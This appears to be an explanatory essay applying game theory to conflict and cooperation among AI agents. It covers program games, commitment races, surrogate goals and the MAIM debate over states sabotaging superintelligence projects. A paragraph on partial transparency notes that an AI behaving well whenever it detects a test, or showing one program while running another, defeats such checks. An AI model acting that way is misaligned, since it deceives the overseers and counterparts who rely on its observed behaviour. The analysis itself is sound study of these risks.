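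Duclaux and colleagues study a more lenient program, which cooperates unless it can prove that the opponent defects. It works less well. The stricter program, which defects unless it can prove that the opponent cooperates, exploits it. Two copies of the lenient program even defect against each other, because each finds a proof that the other will defect, just as two strict copies cooperate because each finds a proof that the other will cooperate.

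Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations of eight kinds of program under replicator dynamics, and every population ended in full cooperation. In most of them, the strict program survived alongside unconditional cooperators, which earn just as much when nobody defects, just as Doves tie with Retaliators. The result depends somewhat on which programs are available, since 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation with ten kinds instead of eight.

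All of this assumes that a program can understand its opponent's code, but a modern AI system consists largely of billions of numbers that nobody can read in that way. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) considers programs that see only a measure of how similar they are to each other. Duclaux and colleagues consider signals that remove some of the uncertainty about which program the opponent is. When programs had to be 80% confident before cooperating, every equilibrium was mutual defection if one type of signal removed 47% of the uncertainty, but every simulated population cooperated if it removed 48%. If the programs had to be certain, only complete transparency was enough for cooperation.

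Duclaux and colleagues prove that, under partial transparency, the stable outcomes in fixed programs are the same as in the ordinary game if both players can change their behaviour without changing what the other sees. An AI system that behaves well whenever it detects a test would have this ability, and so would an agent that shows an opponent one program and runs another.

### The race to commit

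An agent that can bind itself to retaliate can also bind itself to attack. With V = 2, C = 4 and δ = 0.9, a committed hawk gets 20 from a player that adapts to it, while two committed hawks get −10 each. Suppose that two players who both stay adaptable share the prize and get 10 each. If p is the chance that the other player commits to attacking, then doing so oneself is better when

20(1 − p) − 10p > 10(1 − p),

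or p < 1/2. Choosing whether to commit is therefore another Hawk–Dove game, with the same equilibrium share of Hawks, V/C, but higher stakes.

The agent that commits first has the advantage, as long as the other finds out in time. Each agent therefore has a reason to hurry, and may commit before learning that the other already has. An agent may even avoid reading its opponent's code, since a threat it never sees cannot influence it. Researchers call this a commitment race. It could make very capable agents more dangerous to each other than less capable ones that cannot make binding commitments.

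In their 2022 essay "When would AGIs engage in conflict?", Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni argue that intelligence alone would not prevent damaging fights. Capable agents might still hide information, be unable to make binding promises, or settle on incompatible demands. Some might also have goals that make conflict attractive, in which case better bargaining would not help. Conitzer and Oesterheld are more hopeful that transparency will create new ways to cooperate, but they agree that agents may not find them.

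Some proposals aim to make aggression unprofitable without fighting every aggressor. One is to fight back only some of the time. If a victim fights with probability r and otherwise yields, an attacker gains nothing over sharing when

r ≥ V/(V + C).

With V = 2 and C = 4, fighting back one time in three is enough to deter an attack, and with C = 18, one time in ten is enough. At one in three, the victim loses an average of 1/3 when attacked, while a Retaliator, which always fights back, loses 1. This only deters an attacker that knows the probability and believes the victim will stick to it, which readable code could make possible. An attacker that has already committed itself would carry on regardless, but the victim would still lose less than a Retaliator.

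A player could also commit to fight only if the other refuses a fair division. Players in the ordinary mixture of Hawks and Doves average 0.5 each, so both would prefer any division of the prize that gave each of them more than 0.5. But there are many such divisions, and the players may disagree about which is fair. If one insists on 1.2 of the 2 available and the other insists on 1, they fight even though their demands exceed the prize by only 0.2.

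Tobias Baumann proposed surrogate goals to make threats less harmful when someone carries them out. An agent adopts an extra goal that its owner does not care about, such as preserving a worthless object, and responds to threats against that object as it would to threats against something valuable. If the object is slightly easier to threaten, a blackmailer will target it instead. When bargaining fails, the blackmailer destroys the object and the owner loses nothing important. The difficulty is convincing the blackmailer that the agent is as likely to give in over the object as over something valuable.

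Players can also give up their options gradually. Conitzer and Oesterheld compare this to nuclear disarmament, in which each side scraps a few weapons only after verifying that the other has done the same. For AI agents, each step could be a line of code that rules out certain moves. The steps must be ordered so that neither side ever gains by stopping halfway, and in some games no such order exists.

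### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues apply deterrence to states competing to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. They expect states to sabotage any rival project that seems likely to give one country lasting dominance or to escape human control. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney treats MAIM as a forecast that great powers will fear for their survival and stop their rivals by force.

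A state would start by spying, then turn to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think a project could not protect itself from all of this. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building a normal one and cost several hundred billion dollars in total, and insiders could still sabotage it. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend that states make their escalation steps known, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections.

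Despite the nuclear comparison, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply to critics that MAIM means acting before an attack rather than retaliating, as the United States has done against Iran's nuclear programme. This avoids the Retaliator's worst problem, which is that a decisive first strike leaves it unable to respond. But a state may then attack a rival that was not seeking dominance. If letting a bid for dominance succeed would be 50 times as bad as the consequences of sabotage, sabotage seems worthwhile whenever the estimated chance of such a bid is above 2%. At that threshold, most of the projects a state attacked could be harmless.

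States would therefore need to know a great deal about each other's research. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that MAIM assumes AI progress will pass through a stage that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. It also argues that AI systems doing their own research could go from that stage to superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months to years, and that inspections would let states set an earlier threshold for intervening. They also argue that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

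In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford is sceptical of the whole scheme. He and Delaney also question whether any state could gain a decisive lead, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could widen a small lead very quickly.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND separately object that the threat may not be severe enough. A state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it might as well try. Suppose success is worth 100, the project costs 5, and sabotage stops it 90% of the time. Trying is worth 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 5, while giving up is worth 0. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 95% of the time to deter the attempt, unless the saboteur could also impose some further penalty.

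Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined state. The state would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its refusal to negotiate would justify stronger measures. This is a reasonable argument that MAIM would delay such a state, but a weaker argument that it would deter one. The stronger measures would also bring back the danger of a wider war.

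Hendrycks and colleagues also say that MAIM does not depend on knowing who carried out an attack, since a state may avoid risky projects because somebody might sabotage them. This seems right about the threat of sabotage. But they favour cyberattacks partly because these can leave few signs, and training runs often fail on their own. A state that thinks its project failed by accident has received no warning, and one that wrongly suspects sabotage may retaliate against a rival that did nothing. Covert sabotage is therefore poorly suited to an escalation ladder that both sides are supposed to understand.

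### Who chooses the strategies

AI agents may spread for reasons other than the payoffs they earn in contests. A developer might choose a model because customers like it or because a regulator requires it, and then run thousands of copies at once.

The main obstacle for Retaliators is that a few of them cannot invade a stable mixture of Hawks and Doves. Suppose that V = 2 and C = 4, and that Retaliators replace part of a population of half Hawks and half Doves. If Retaliators make up more than about 40% of the new population, the Hawks die out under ordinary replicator dynamics. Natural selection would not produce such a jump, but a company with a large share of the market could do so with a single update. An update could also remove the Retaliators just as suddenly, or give all of them the same fault.

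Developers' interests therefore matter more than the agents' payoffs in individual contests. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* and other work on program games analyze which program an agent's designer should submit. As Conitzer and Oesterheld point out, this leaves open how an agent should reason for itself. It also leaves open whether designers will want peaceful agents. A company loses money whenever two of its own agents fight, so it would have them share even if neither could retaliate. When its agents meet a competitor's, it has the same incentive as any other player to commit first to attacking.
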